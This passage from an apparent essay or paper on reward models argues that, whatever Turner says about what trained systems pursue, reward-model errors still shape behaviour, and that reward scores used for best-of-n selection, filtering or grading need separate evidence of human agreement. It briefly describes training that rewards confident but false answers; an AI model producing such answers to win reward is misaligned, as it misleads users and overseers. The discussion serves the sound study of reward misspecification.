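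Even if Turner is right about what trained systems pursue, errors in the reward still affect what they do. If a reward model overrates confident but false answers, training strengthens whatever produces them, whether or not the policy pursues reward. A training signal has to match people's judgement of the answers the policy produces during training, but it doesn't have to describe their values. This requirement is close to the second reading of "represents", in which the reward stands in for people.

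Developers also use reward models outside training, to choose the best of several answers, filter data or grade other models. The score then directly determines which answer counts as better. Pukdee and colleagues, for example, used one reward model's scores to determine the correct answers when they tested other reward models. Viewing reward as a training signal gives no reason to trust such scores, so anyone who relies on them needs separate evidence that people would agree with them.
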